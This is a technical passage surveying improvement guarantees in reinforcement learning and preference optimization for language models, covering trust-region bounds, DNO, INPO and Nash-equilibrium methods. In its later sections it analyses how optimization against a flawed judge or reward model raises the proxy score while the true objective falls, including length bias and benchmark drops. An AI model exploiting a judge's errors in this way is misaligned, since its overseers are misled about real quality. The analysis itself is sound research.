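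The ratio is especially misleading when the vocabulary is large, as it is in a language model. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare two changes in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping limits, but moves only about 0.01 of the total probability. Lowering a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19, yet the ratio of 0.808 is within the limits. A paper that reports only its clipping range therefore gives no upper limit on the divergence in the theorem.

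### The classical bound at 4,096 tokens

A language model usually gets one reward R for the whole response, with no discounting. Setting γ = 1 makes the TRPO penalty infinite, so the finite number of tokens T has to take over the role of 1/(1 − γ). If ρ_t is the ratio for token t, the exact change in average reward is the average, over the old policy's responses, of

R × (ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_T − 1).

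A product of thousands of ratios varies too much between responses to be a practical training signal. The token-level surrogate replaces the expression in brackets with the sum of ρ_t − 1. For two tokens with ratios of 1.1, the bracketed expression is 0.21 and the sum is 0.20. For 4,096 tokens with ratios of 1.001, the bracketed expression is about 59 and the sum is about 4.1.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, bound this error for rewards between 0 and 1. Let D be the largest per-token total variation between the two policies in any context, where a context is the prompt plus the text so far. The new policy's average advantage in any context is at most 2D, and by token t the two policies' distributions over contexts can differ by at most (t − 1)D. Together, these limits give a total error of at most 2T(T − 1)D² over all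 T tokens. If δ is the largest per-token KL, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of T(T − 1)δ.

For T = 4,096 and δ = 0.0001, the bound is 1,677. Since the average reward cannot change by more than 1, this bound is uninformative.

The old and new policies can also differ before any training step. Developers often generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and these programs may round numbers differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks process the token. Li and colleagues give an example in which a token has a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. One such token violates a per-token limit of 0.0001.

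### Tighter bounds and where they fall below 1

The classical bound assumes the context distribution can drift by the full D at every token. Li and colleagues derive several tighter limits on this drift. KL adds up over tokens, so by Pinsker's inequality the drift grows at most with the square root of t. This gives the Pinsker-marginal bound of (4/3) × T^1.5 × δ. The mixed bound limits the drift at every position by the divergence between complete responses. Its KL version is 2T√(δ × KL_seq), where KL_seq is the sum over tokens of the average KL. The adaptive bound uses the average total variation at each position in place of the maximum, so it helps most when only a few positions have changed.

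They evaluate these for T = 4,096, δ = 0.0001 and KL_seq = 0.01. The last column applies if the developer has also measured total variation directly and found a maximum of 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole response.

| Bound | Limit on context drift | Error bound from KL | With total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | grows with t | 1,677 | 839 |
| Coupling | grows with t, up to 1 | 113.8 | 79.9 |
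| Pinsker-marginal | grows with √t | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Adaptive, worst case | depends on position | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | same at every token | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The best figure is about 409 times smaller than the classical one, but it is still above 1. According to the abstract, the method enables the first non-vacuous improvement guarantees for long responses, but this example does not provide one.

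A smaller per-token KL brings the bound below 1. At 4,096 tokens, the Pinsker-marginal bound drops below 1 once δ is under about 0.0000029, and at δ = 0.000001 it is 0.35. For the same δ, the mixed bound is 0.82 if we keep KL_seq at 0.01. However, KL_seq cannot exceed 0.0041 when each of the 4,096 tokens has a KL of at most 0.000001, and with that value the mixed bound is 0.52.

An error bound below 1 can still be too large to certify anything useful. If KL_seq is at most 0.0041, the total variation between complete responses is at most 0.045, so the average reward can change by at most 0.045. A certificate would need a surrogate gain above 0.35, most of which would have to be error. The Pinsker-marginal bound falls below the largest possible change in reward only if δ is under about 0.000000017, and then no update can change the average reward by more than 0.006.

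Checking such a claim therefore requires putting the reported response length T and divergence into the formula for the bound, then comparing the result with the measured surrogate gain. A bound that grows more slowly with T can still exceed that gain, in which case it does not guarantee improvement.

### What masking a response can certify

Li and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking to keep training within the required divergence. For each batch, the algorithm:

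1. computes the exact KL at every token of every sampled response, using the full vocabulary;
2. drops a response from the update if any of its tokens has a KL above δ;
3. updates the policy on the remaining responses, dividing by the original batch size.

One objection to masking individual tokens is that it changes the training loss but not the divergence between the two policies. The same objection applies to masking whole responses. The theorem requires the KL divergence to be at most δ in every context the old policy could reach, and masking a sampled response does not change how either policy behaves in that response's contexts.

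Li and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark and an appendix. The mask removes nothing if the condition holds everywhere. If it fails anywhere, the error bound is invalid. Even a very low rejection rate then does not limit the difference between the masked and unmasked surrogates, because the rejected responses can have extremely large ratios.

A sample without rejections does not prove that the condition holds. Suppose the policies differ in only one context, which appears in one of every 10,000 responses on average, and the KL there is 1. The maximum is then 1, but KL_seq is only 0.0001. A batch of 512 responses has about a 95% chance of missing that context. Larger batches give a better estimate of how often violations occur, but no finite sample can establish the maximum over all contexts.

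Rejections are more informative, since a single one proves that the condition is false for the chosen δ. Li and colleagues recommend keeping the acceptance rate above 70%. A run with 30% rejections already violates the assumption behind its error bound, though the threshold may still be a sensible indicator of stable training. The mask compares the policies before the gradient step, so a guarantee for the updated policy would need a new check.

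Their appendix gives a bound that does not need the global condition. It subtracts three amounts from the masked surrogate gain: the rejection rate, the total variation between complete responses, and a limit on the error among accepted responses. At 70% acceptance, the rejection rate alone is 0.3. They limit the error among accepted responses by restricting every token's ratio, but this limit grows exponentially with length. They also note that the bound does not describe the algorithm's actual update once some responses are masked.

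Longer responses are less likely to pass under this rule, which biases the training data towards shorter reasoning. If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of exceeding δ, a 500-token response passes about 95% of the time and a 4,096-token response about 66%. Li and colleagues offer variants that average over the length of the response. They reduce this bias but no longer test the maximum.

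They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2025 AIME competition. Masking kept the training and generation programs in closer agreement, while PPO clipping made the mismatch worse. The successful maximum-KL threshold was 0.05. At 4,096 tokens, the Pinsker-marginal bound for that threshold is about 2,600, which is too large to guarantee improvement. The experiment therefore supports masking as a way to stabilise training but does not test the guarantee.

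### Average and position-weighted divergence

Two methods from 2026 still work on individual tokens but use divergence instead of the ratio to choose which updates to block. In DPPO, Qi and colleagues block an update that would move the policy further away at a token where the divergence already exceeds a threshold, but always allow updates that bring the policy back. They prove two bounds for rewards between −1 and 1. One subtracts 2T(T − 1)D², as in the classical bound, and the other subtracts 4D̄, where D̄ is the total variation summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over responses.

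The average form can never certify an improvement, although D̄ is easy to estimate from samples. At each token, the surrogate gain is at most twice the total variation, so the total surrogate gain is at most 2D̄. Subtracting the penalty of 4D̄ therefore leaves a negative number unless the policy has not changed. Qi and colleagues describe this form as tighter for long responses, which is true relative to the maximum form, but the smaller penalty still exceeds every possible gain.

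DPPO saves memory by using a lower bound on the divergence. Its simplest version treats all tokens other than the sampled one as a single category, and another tracks the 20 most likely tokens. A token can therefore pass the test even when the true divergence exceeds the threshold.

The experiments still give good reasons to control the divergence. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. DPPO did so, while methods without a trust region collapsed. At most 0.5% of updates lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in response to a negative advantage, and blocking only these was enough to stabilise an otherwise unstable method.

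The choice of reference policy also mattered. Some systems recompute the old probabilities in the training program and measure divergence from those, but DPPO collapsed when it did this. The theory also requires measuring divergence from the policy that generated the data, so reports of divergence should state which program supplied the old probabilities.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, account for a token's position, because a change at one token affects the context of every later token. In their error bound, the weight on the divergence at token t is proportional to the number of tokens remaining, T − t. Their method, CPPO, applies a stricter threshold early in the response and relaxes it towards the end. It also limits the weighted average divergence of the text so far, so a response that has already drifted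 has less room for further change.

If these limits hold at every token, the error for rewards between −1 and 1 is at most

2T(T − 1) × δ × δ_b/w_min.

δ is now the total-variation threshold at the first token, δ_b is the limit on the running average, and w_min is the weight on the last token. In one of their experiments, these were 0.15, 0.015 and 0.8, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. At 8,192 tokens the bound is about 377,000. A uniform threshold of 0.15 would give about 3 million, so the new bound is eight times tighter, as the theory predicts, and far too large to guarantee anything.

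The theorem also assumes that the limits hold throughout every response, but the algorithm blocks only some of the updates that would break them. For models without earlier instruction training, Mao and colleagues set δ_b from the divergence observed in each response, within a fixed range, so the limit can loosen when the policy drifts.

CPPO scored higher than DPPO on all four models. Its average over three years of AIME problems was 31.9% on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 28.2% for DPPO, and 54.8% on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, compared with 49.2%. Randomly reassigning the thresholds to different positions reduced the benefit, which supports the argument about early tokens. Trust Region Masking with the maximum rule did worse here than in Li and colleagues' own test, scoring only 20.3% on the larger model, compared with 38.2% for GRPO.

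Each of these scores is the best a method reached within a fixed number of training steps, so a method could have the highest score even if its performance fell after many updates.

### The reward inside these bounds

The trust-region penalties for language models limit the error from changing the policy but do not account for errors in the reward. The proofs require R to stay within a known range, but they do not require it to measure what the designer wants. If a reward model supplies the scores, the proofs apply to Ĵ, as in exact policy iteration.

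Most of the experiments above used mathematics problems with a checker for the final answer, so the reward was less likely to be wrong. Qi and colleagues also trained two models against Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a learned reward model. DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO and reached a higher final value, but this is a gain in the proxy objective Ĵ. One of the models then achieved a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is also a proxy because the benchmark uses a language model as its judge.

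Achiam's bound can include an error in the reward, because c can cover any difference between estimated and true advantages. The earlier judge adds 0.2 to long answers, which make up 30% of the current policy's answers and 80% of the candidate's. It therefore overstates the advantage of a long answer by 0.14 and understates that of a short one by 0.06, so c is 0.14. If the candidate differs only in how often its answers are long, the total variation is 0.5 and the penalty in the one-step setting is 2 × 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.14. Subtracting this penalty from the estimated gain of 0.08 gives a lower bound of −0.06, which is consistent with the true change of −0.02.

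With the right value of c, the judge's largest error over all possible responses, the bound would not have certified this update. A smaller step would not change this, because it reduces the gain and the penalty in the same proportion. But finding c again requires information from outside the judge.

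## Checking a claim of monotone improvement in iterative preference optimization

Iterative preference optimization trains a language model in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, an oracle compares them, and the next policy learns from the comparisons. These methods can work without a numerical reward, so their improvement guarantees are usually about win rate, meaning that each new policy beats the previous one according to the oracle. Such a guarantee can hold in every round even if the final policy loses to the first.

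The main example is Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a 2024 method from Microsoft Research. Rosset and colleagues write that it "enjoys monotonic improvement across iterations". They derive this for an ideal version of the algorithm, but their experiments use a practical version that differs in several ways.

### The ideal update and its margin

Let π_t be the policy at the start of round t. DNO scores a response y by how often it would beat a random response from that policy:

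w_t(x, y) = the average of P(y beats y′), with y′ drawn from π_t.

The average of w_t over prompts and over the responses of another policy π is the win rate of π against π_t, written W(π, π_t). The ideal next policy π* is the one that maximises

W(π, π_t) − η × KL(π ‖ π_t),

where KL is averaged over prompts. The number η sets the cost of moving away from π_t, so a larger η means a smaller step.

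If the policy stays at π_t, this expression equals ½, because a policy wins half its comparisons with itself and the KL term is zero. The maximum cannot be lower than that, so

W(π*, π_t) ≥ ½ + η × KL(π* ‖ π_t).

The proof for Trust Region Policy Optimization uses the same reasoning but subtracts a penalty because the states the new policy will visit are unknown. Here the prompts stay the same and the opponent is fixed during the round, so the expression contains the exact win rate and the inequality holds for steps of any size.

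The exact margin is larger. The maximiser has the form

π*(y | x) = π_t(y | x) × exp(w_t(x, y)/η) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives w_t = η log(π*/π_t) + η log Z. Averaged over responses from π*, the right side is η KL(π* ‖ π_t) + η log Z, and the left side is W(π*, π_t). Averaged over responses from π_t, the right side is −η KL(π_t ‖ π*) + η log Z, and the left side is ½. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

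W(π*, π_t) = ½ + η × [KL(π* ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ π*)].

The margin is zero only if the policy does not change, which happens when all the responses it gives to a prompt have the same w_t.

If a proxy judge supplies the labels, the inequality applies to that judge's preferences. Randomly flipping labels at a fixed rate below one half shrinks the true margin without reversing it, but a flaw in the judge can reverse it.

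### What the learned policy needs

A developer cannot compute π* directly for a language model, so DNO approximates it by regression. For each pair of responses, it adjusts the new policy until η times the difference in their log(π/π_t) matches the difference in their w_t. The learned policy is close to π* under four conditions:

- The algorithm has exact access to P, and so to w_t. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating w_t for a single response to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 comparisons.
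- The set of policies the network can represent contains π*.
- The training pairs cover the responses that π* and the learned policy would give.
- There are enough pairs for an accurate regression.

Rosset and colleagues prove that the squared total variation between the learned policy and π*, averaged over prompts, is at most proportional to C/N, where N is the number of training pairs and C measures how poorly those pairs cover the relevant responses. C can be as large as the product of the two policies' probabilities for some response, divided by the product of its probabilities of appearing on each side of a training pair. If both policies give a response 40% of the time but it makes up only 1% of the samples on each side, this ratio is 0.4²/0.01² = 1,600.

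Their theorem bounds the distance to π*, so bounding the win rate takes another step. Since w_t lies between 0 and 1, the learned policy's win rate differs from that of π* by at most the total variation between them. The learned policy is therefore guaranteed to beat π_t if the total variation is smaller than the margin by which π* beats π_t, but that margin can be tiny. Suppose the current policy splits its probability 50/50 between two responses and π* splits it 55/45. At η = 0.2, the margin is 0.002. A learned policy that put just over 0.4% of its probability on responses that always lose would have a win rate below one half.

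As training approaches a policy it can no longer improve, the steps and their margins shrink towards zero, but the regression error may not. A claim that every round improves the policy is therefore hardest to support late in a run.

### What the practical version changes

In each round, the algorithm that Rosset and colleagues tested:

1. samples five responses per prompt from the current policy and adds an answer that GPT-4-Turbo wrote;
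2. asks GPT-4-Turbo to score all six answers on a six-point scale;
3. keeps pairs in which the better answer scored 5 or 6 and the other at least two points lower (one point if the better answer came from the policy in training);
4. trains on these pairs with the loss from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model.

The ideal regression's target for each pair is σ(w_t(y) − w_t(y′)). Since w_t lies between 0 and 1, this target is at most σ(1), about 0.73. The practical version sets the target to 1 for every pair it keeps. No finite change in log probabilities reaches a target of 1, so the size of the step also depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. Rosset and colleagues argue that rescaling w_t and η makes up for much of this difference, and they keep only large-margin pairs for the same reason. They acknowledge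 that the resulting method can be described as an iterative form of DPO.

The theory also assumes that the preference between two answers depends only on the prompt and those answers. In practice, GPT-4-Turbo saw all six answers together, so the other four could affect its scores. The average score for its own prewritten answers fell from 4.99 to 4.62 and then 4.59 as the trained policy improved. The prompts also changed between rounds, which may explain some of the drop. Rosset and colleagues are unsure whether the drop indicates a deeper problem.

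The practical version returns whichever policy did best on validation data, and the paper offers this as a further reason to expect monotonic improvement. Selecting the policy this way ensures that it scores at least as well as the starting policy on that data. But any training method that keeps its best checkpoint has the same guarantee, and the selection does not ensure that each round improves the policy.

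### The AlpacaEval result

The headline result from 2024 was a rise from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0, the highest win rate for a model with 7 billion parameters at the time. The benchmark has 805 prompts and measures how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4-Turbo. The two figures come from different measures. The 7% is the raw win rate before training, and the 33% is the final win rate after a correction for response length. The results for each round were:

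| Round | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | MT-Bench (1–10) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.99% | 10.76% | 6.88 | 1,174 |
| 1 | 10.67% | 8.96% | 6.53 | 2,795 |
| 2 | 16.94% | 14.61% | 7.42 | 2,782 |
| 3 | 26.74% | 21.81% | 7.21 | 2,539 |
| 4 | 29.08% | 22.93% | 7.24 | 3,033 |
| 5 | 34.98% | 32.06% | 6.75 | 2,856 |
| 6 | 34.38% | 33.05% | 6.97 | 2,683 |

Both win rates rose a great deal overall, but the length-controlled rate fell in the first round and the raw rate fell in the last. The score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, fell in three of the six rounds. These drops do not contradict the theorem, because none of these columns measures the win rate against the previous policy.

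GPT-4-Turbo wrote the example answers, labelled the training pairs, judged the benchmark and supplied the opposing answers, so part of the gain could reflect its particular preferences. Rosset and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval rankings correlate closely with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. That correlation is across a range of models and may be weaker for a model trained on the judge's own labels. They also interpret the first-round jump in length as optimization towards "a spurious signal".

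In a smaller run of three rounds, the raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 7% to 25%, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems with checkable answers, fell from 63.5% to 54.2%. The average over six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, including GSM8K, rose from 65.2% to 67.5%.

### Wins over the previous policy need not add up

Even the ideal version of DNO can end with a policy that loses to the first one. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, where A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The first policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Against this policy, A has a win rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. B has a win rate of 0.15, and C has a win rate of 0.85.

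With η = 0.2, the ideal update multiplies the three probabilities by e^2.5, e^0.75 and e^4.25, or about 12, 2 and 70. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.57, 0.01 and 0.41. The new policy beats the old one 64% of the time. The two KL divergences are 0.37 and 0.33, so the exact formula also gives ½ + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.64. The inequality in the paper guarantees at least 57%.

Repeating the update gives the following policies. The last column shows the highest win rate that any opponent could achieve against each one.

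| Policy | A | B | C | Wins against previous | Wins against first | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | – | 85% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 64% | 64% | 78% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 73% | 81% | 89% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 56% | 83% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 78% | 30% | 78% |

The policy moves from A to C because C beats A, and then from C to B because B beats C. The fifth update produces a policy that beats its predecessor by the largest margin but loses to the first policy 70% of the time. A developer would discover this only by also comparing new policies with a fixed earlier one.

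Smaller steps do not prevent the cycling. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a family of updates that includes DNO's ideal step. In one example, three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability ½ + a, for any a between 0 and ½. The policy that gives each answer a third of the time is a fixed point, meaning the update leaves it unchanged. But if each update is anchored only to the current policy, any small departure from this point makes the policy oscillate persistently, whatever the step size.

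Anchoring the update partly to a fixed reference policy can make it stable. In their model, the anchor is proportional to π_t^α × π_ref^(1−α), and DNO corresponds to α = 1. With 70% preferences (a = 0.2) and η = 0.2, their formula makes the fixed point unstable when α is above about 0.82. A separate theorem guarantees convergence from any starting policy, but in this example it requires α below about 0.13. When α is below 1, however, the new policy does not maximise W(π, π_t) − η KL(π ‖ π_t), so DNO's inequality does not apply and the new policy may lose to its predecessor.

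Chen and colleagues tested these dynamics on preferences built from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. They simulated the updates on 118 cyclic sets of four responses and found that oscillations generally grew with α and with the step size. Another 4,924 sets had a consistent ranking. These counts do not show how common cycles are in people's preferences, because they compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, which can itself create cycles.

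Language-model judges can also have cyclic preferences. *ELSPR* (2025) describes significant non-transitivity even in GPT-4 and notes that earlier attempts to fix it with six prompt templates had limited success. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies the problem in GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo on AlpacaEval, the benchmark DNO used. DNO's practical version ranks the six answers to each prompt by a single set of scores, so the training labels cannot contain a cycle, but the judge's pairwise preferences still could.

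### When expected reward does rise

The problem disappears if the oracle follows the Bradley–Terry model, because w_t(x, y) then increases with the reward r(x, y), whatever the current policy is. The ideal update multiplies each probability by exp(w_t/η), which also increases with r. Reweighting a distribution by an increasing function of r cannot lower its average r, so expected reward never falls at an ideal step, for any prompt.

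For example, if A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and 2 and the starting point is again (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the initial average reward is 1.0. At η = 0.2, the ideal update gives about (0.70, 0.03, 0.27), with an average reward of 1.24.

The win-rate inequality alone would not establish monotone improvement in average reward, since a policy can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. The ideal update avoids this because it never lowers the average reward for any prompt. A learned update only approximates the ideal one, so reward could still fall sharply on rare prompts even if the average error is small.

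Under Bradley–Terry, each policy also wins at least half of its comparisons with every earlier policy, not only the previous one. Each update multiplies the probabilities by an increasing function of reward, and the product of such functions is also increasing, so every later policy is an earlier one reweighted towards higher rewards.

When the oracle is a reward model, this guarantee covers only Ĵ, and it does not ensure that responses stay varied. Chen and colleagues prove that with α = 1 and a consistent ranking of this kind, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top-ranked response. If the judge is flawed, that response may be a poor one.

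### What equilibrium methods guarantee instead

When preferences contain cycles, there may be no best response for a policy to move towards. Researchers therefore treat training as a game between two policies, each trained to beat the other. A Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with every other policy. In the three-answer cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. Beating one chosen opponent is a weaker property, since a policy that beats its predecessor may lose to many others.

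The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this equilibrium. It is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against the policy, minus the policy's lowest win rate against any opponent. These two numbers add to 1, so if the best opponent wins 85% of the time, the gap is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. In the cyclic example, the gap rises from 0.70 for the first policy to 0.95 for the fourth, even though each new policy beats the one before it.

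A mixture that picks one of the six policies at random has a gap of 0.31, smaller than that of any single policy. The ideal version of DNO returns this kind of mixture and converges to equilibrium only on average. But using a mixture means storing every policy, and Rosset and colleagues call it unrealistic in practice.

In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues bound the mixture's gap after T rounds. With the standard update, the gap is at most 4√D/√T, where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. They also propose an optimistic update, which uses the previous round's win rates to predict the next round's and reduces the bound to 4√D/T.

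D can be large for a language model. If the starting policy can produce some 100-token response with an average probability of one half per token, D is at least 69. It then takes at least 1,110 rounds for the standard limit to fall below 1, the largest possible gap, and 34 for the optimistic limit. Experiments usually run for about three rounds, so neither limit guarantees anything about the resulting policies.

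### Guarantees for the last policy

Most developers deploy the last policy, which calls for a different kind of result. One approach adds a penalty that keeps both players close to a fixed reference policy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, use the payoff

W(π, π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Their method, INPO, also avoids estimating w_t. Comparing a response with a random one from the current policy gives an unbiased sample of its win rate, so one label per pair is enough. They prove that the average policy's gap in this penalised game shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but their algorithm returns the last policy. The later paper on optimistic updates notes that the last policy also converges, and that this depends on the KL terms.

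The equilibrium of the penalised game does not guarantee a win rate of one half. Rearranging the payoff shows that the equilibrium policy π* satisfies

W(π*, π′) ≥ ½ + τ [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)].

At τ = 0.01, an opponent whose KL divergence from the reference is larger by 20 could therefore win up to 70% of comparisons.

INPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 16.0% to 41.5% in three rounds, while iterative DPO reached 28.5%. A separate preference model supplied the training labels and GPT-4 Turbo judged the benchmark, so the evaluation was more independent than DNO's. However, each training pair consisted of the best and worst of eight responses to a prompt, while the proof assumes random pairs.

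Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, remove the penalty's effect on the final result by updating the reference policy. With a fixed reference, their last policy approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, and the upper bound on its distance from that equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The method then makes that equilibrium the new reference and repeats the process. They prove that if each penalised game is solved exactly, every update brings the reference closer, in KL divergence, to an equilibrium of the original game, until it reaches one.

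This also guarantees monotone improvement, but in distance to equilibrium. A policy can move closer to equilibrium and still lose to its predecessor. In practice, Wang and colleagues cannot tell when training has reached the penalised equilibrium, so they update the reference policy after a fixed number of steps.

The optimistic update can reach the original equilibrium without a penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that its last policy converges at a geometric rate if the Nash policy is unique. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves similar convergence after an initial phase, assuming that some Nash policy gives every response a positive probability. That assumption is hard to satisfy with language models, because every Nash policy gives zero probability to any response that loses to every other response more than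 half the time.

Another way to avoid optimizing against only the latest policy is to train against several earlier ones. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted set of past policies as opponents, while DNO and INPO use only the current one. The paper's convergence result again concerns the average policy in the long run.

### Errors in P and responses that training never samples

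These equilibrium guarantees treat P as correct. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) instead maximise the lowest win rate over all opponents and over a set of plausible preference functions. The set contains every function whose KL divergence from the estimated one, summed over pairs of responses, is at most a chosen ρ. If the true preferences are in the set, the lower bound on the win rate holds for them too.

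The size of ρ determines which errors the bound covers. For a single pair, ρ = 0.005 covers the case where an estimated 55% preference is really 50%. If a judge flaw turns a true preference of 10% into 90%, covering that pair requires ρ = 1.76. A larger ρ protects against larger errors but lowers the guaranteed win rate, so choosing it well requires some knowledge of how wrong the judge can be.

Even a correct oracle doesn't help with responses it is never given. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which INPO's gap stays above a constant until the number of samples is exponential in 1/τ. With τ = 0.01, INPO could use about 900 million response pairs and still have at least a 95% chance of making no useful progress. This is a worst case, but it shows that repeated sampling from the current policy may not find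 the responses that matter.

Their algorithm, ENPO, adds a second policy that looks for responses about which the current data leave the most uncertainty. Its guarantee avoids the exponential dependence on 1/τ but applies only to the mixture of all the policies or to the policy with the smallest gap. Finding that policy requires measuring each one against its strongest possible opponent. The number of samples the theoretical algorithm needs per round also grows with the cube of the round number, so Nan and colleagues tested a simpler version.

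The experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with a learned reward model as the oracle. At its default step size, INPO raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, from 36.4% to 50.8%. With steps eight times larger, it scored 17.7% and fell below the starting model on all four reported measures in every run. The simpler version of ENPO reached 55.1% at this larger step size.

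INPO's reward model gives every response a single score, so cyclic preferences cannot explain the drop. With this oracle and these settings, every policy produced by the ideal INPO update is the starting policy reweighted towards higher-scoring responses, so its average reward under that model cannot fall below the starting level. Either the learned updates were far from the ideal ones, or the reward model and the benchmark judges ranked answers differently. The benchmark scores alone cannot separate these explanations, but measuring the training reward at each round would help.

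## Working out whether a proxy gain is a true gain

When a judge supplies the rewards, the theorems for all three families of methods are about Ĵ or about win rates according to that judge. To learn anything about J, we also need to know which responses the judge gets wrong and whether the update makes those responses more common.

### The change in average error

Let e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r(x, y) be the judge's error on a response (written b in the discussion of conservative policy iteration). Averaging r = r̂ − e over each policy's responses and subtracting gives

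J(π′) − J(π) = [Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π)] − [average e under π′ − average e under π].

The true gain is the proxy gain minus the change in average error. A constant error cancels, so errors matter only when an update moves probability between responses with different errors.

Let the spread of e be its largest value minus its smallest. Total variation measures how much probability moves, and each unit moved changes the average error by at most the spread. Therefore

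true gain ≥ proxy gain − spread × total variation.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to replace total variation with √(KL/2), so the average error can change by at most the error's spread times √(KL/2). For a spread of 0.2 and a KL divergence of 0.01, that limit is about 0.014, so a proxy gain of 0.02 must include a true gain of at least about 0.006.

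In the earlier length-bias example, the spread is 0.2, the total variation is 0.5 and the proxy gain is 0.08, so the lower bound is −0.02. This equals the true change, whereas Achiam's bound gave −0.06.

The bound is only as good as the value used for the spread. If r and r̂ both range from 0 to 1 and we know nothing else about the judge, the spread could be as large as 2. The proxy gain is at most 1 per unit of probability moved, so with a spread of 2 the bound can never certify an improvement. The two rewards must also be on the same scale, which a learned reward model does not ensure.

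A limit on how far a policy can move from its starting point doesn't show which of two policies is riskier. In an example from Wahi, three outputs start out equally likely and have a true value of zero, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1. One policy changes the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, at a KL divergence of 0.280, and its overestimate falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another changes them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, at a divergence of only 0.013, and its overestimate rises to 0.40.

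### Why a smaller step does not help

For a policy that chooses among whole responses, a mixture update changes average reward in exact proportion to its step size α:

J(π_new) − J(π) = α × [J(π′) − J(π)].

The same formula holds for Ĵ. If the candidate π′ has a higher Ĵ but a lower J than π, every step towards it raises the proxy and lowers the true objective, however small α is.

In the multi-step setting, small steps limit the error from visiting new states, but an error in the reward changes the gain itself, so no step size can correct it.

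The formula also implies that a trusted test should compare π with the full candidate rather than with the small update. With the step of 0.012 from the length-bias example, the update changes J so little that detecting the change takes about 7,000 times as many trusted labels as detecting the full candidate's effect.

### The covariance condition

Most preference methods for language models aim at a different kind of update, exponential reweighting. For a starting policy π₀ and a reweighting strength λ, the new policy is

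π_λ(y) = π₀(y) × exp(λ r̂(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy maximises Ĵ(π) − KL(π ‖ π₀)/λ. The ideal update in Direct Nash Optimization has the same form, with w_t in place of r̂ and 1/η in place of λ.

As λ increases, the probability of a response changes at the rate π_λ(y) × [r̂(y) − Ĵ(π_λ)], so responses that score above the current average gain and the rest lose. Multiplying by r(y) and adding up over responses gives

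dJ/dλ = the average of r × (r̂ − Ĵ) under π_λ = Cov(r, r̂).

The true objective rises exactly while the true reward r and the proxy score r̂ have positive covariance *under the current policy*, meaning that responses with above-average scores tend to have above-average true rewards. Replacing r with r̂ turns the covariance into the variance of r̂, which is never negative, so the proxy score never falls. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses the same identity for a change in the mix of prompts.

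Since r = r̂ − e, we can also write dJ/dλ = Var(r̂) − Cov(e, r̂), which is the error decomposition expressed as rates. Var(r̂) is the rate at which the proxy score grows, and Cov(e, r̂) is the rate at which the average error grows.

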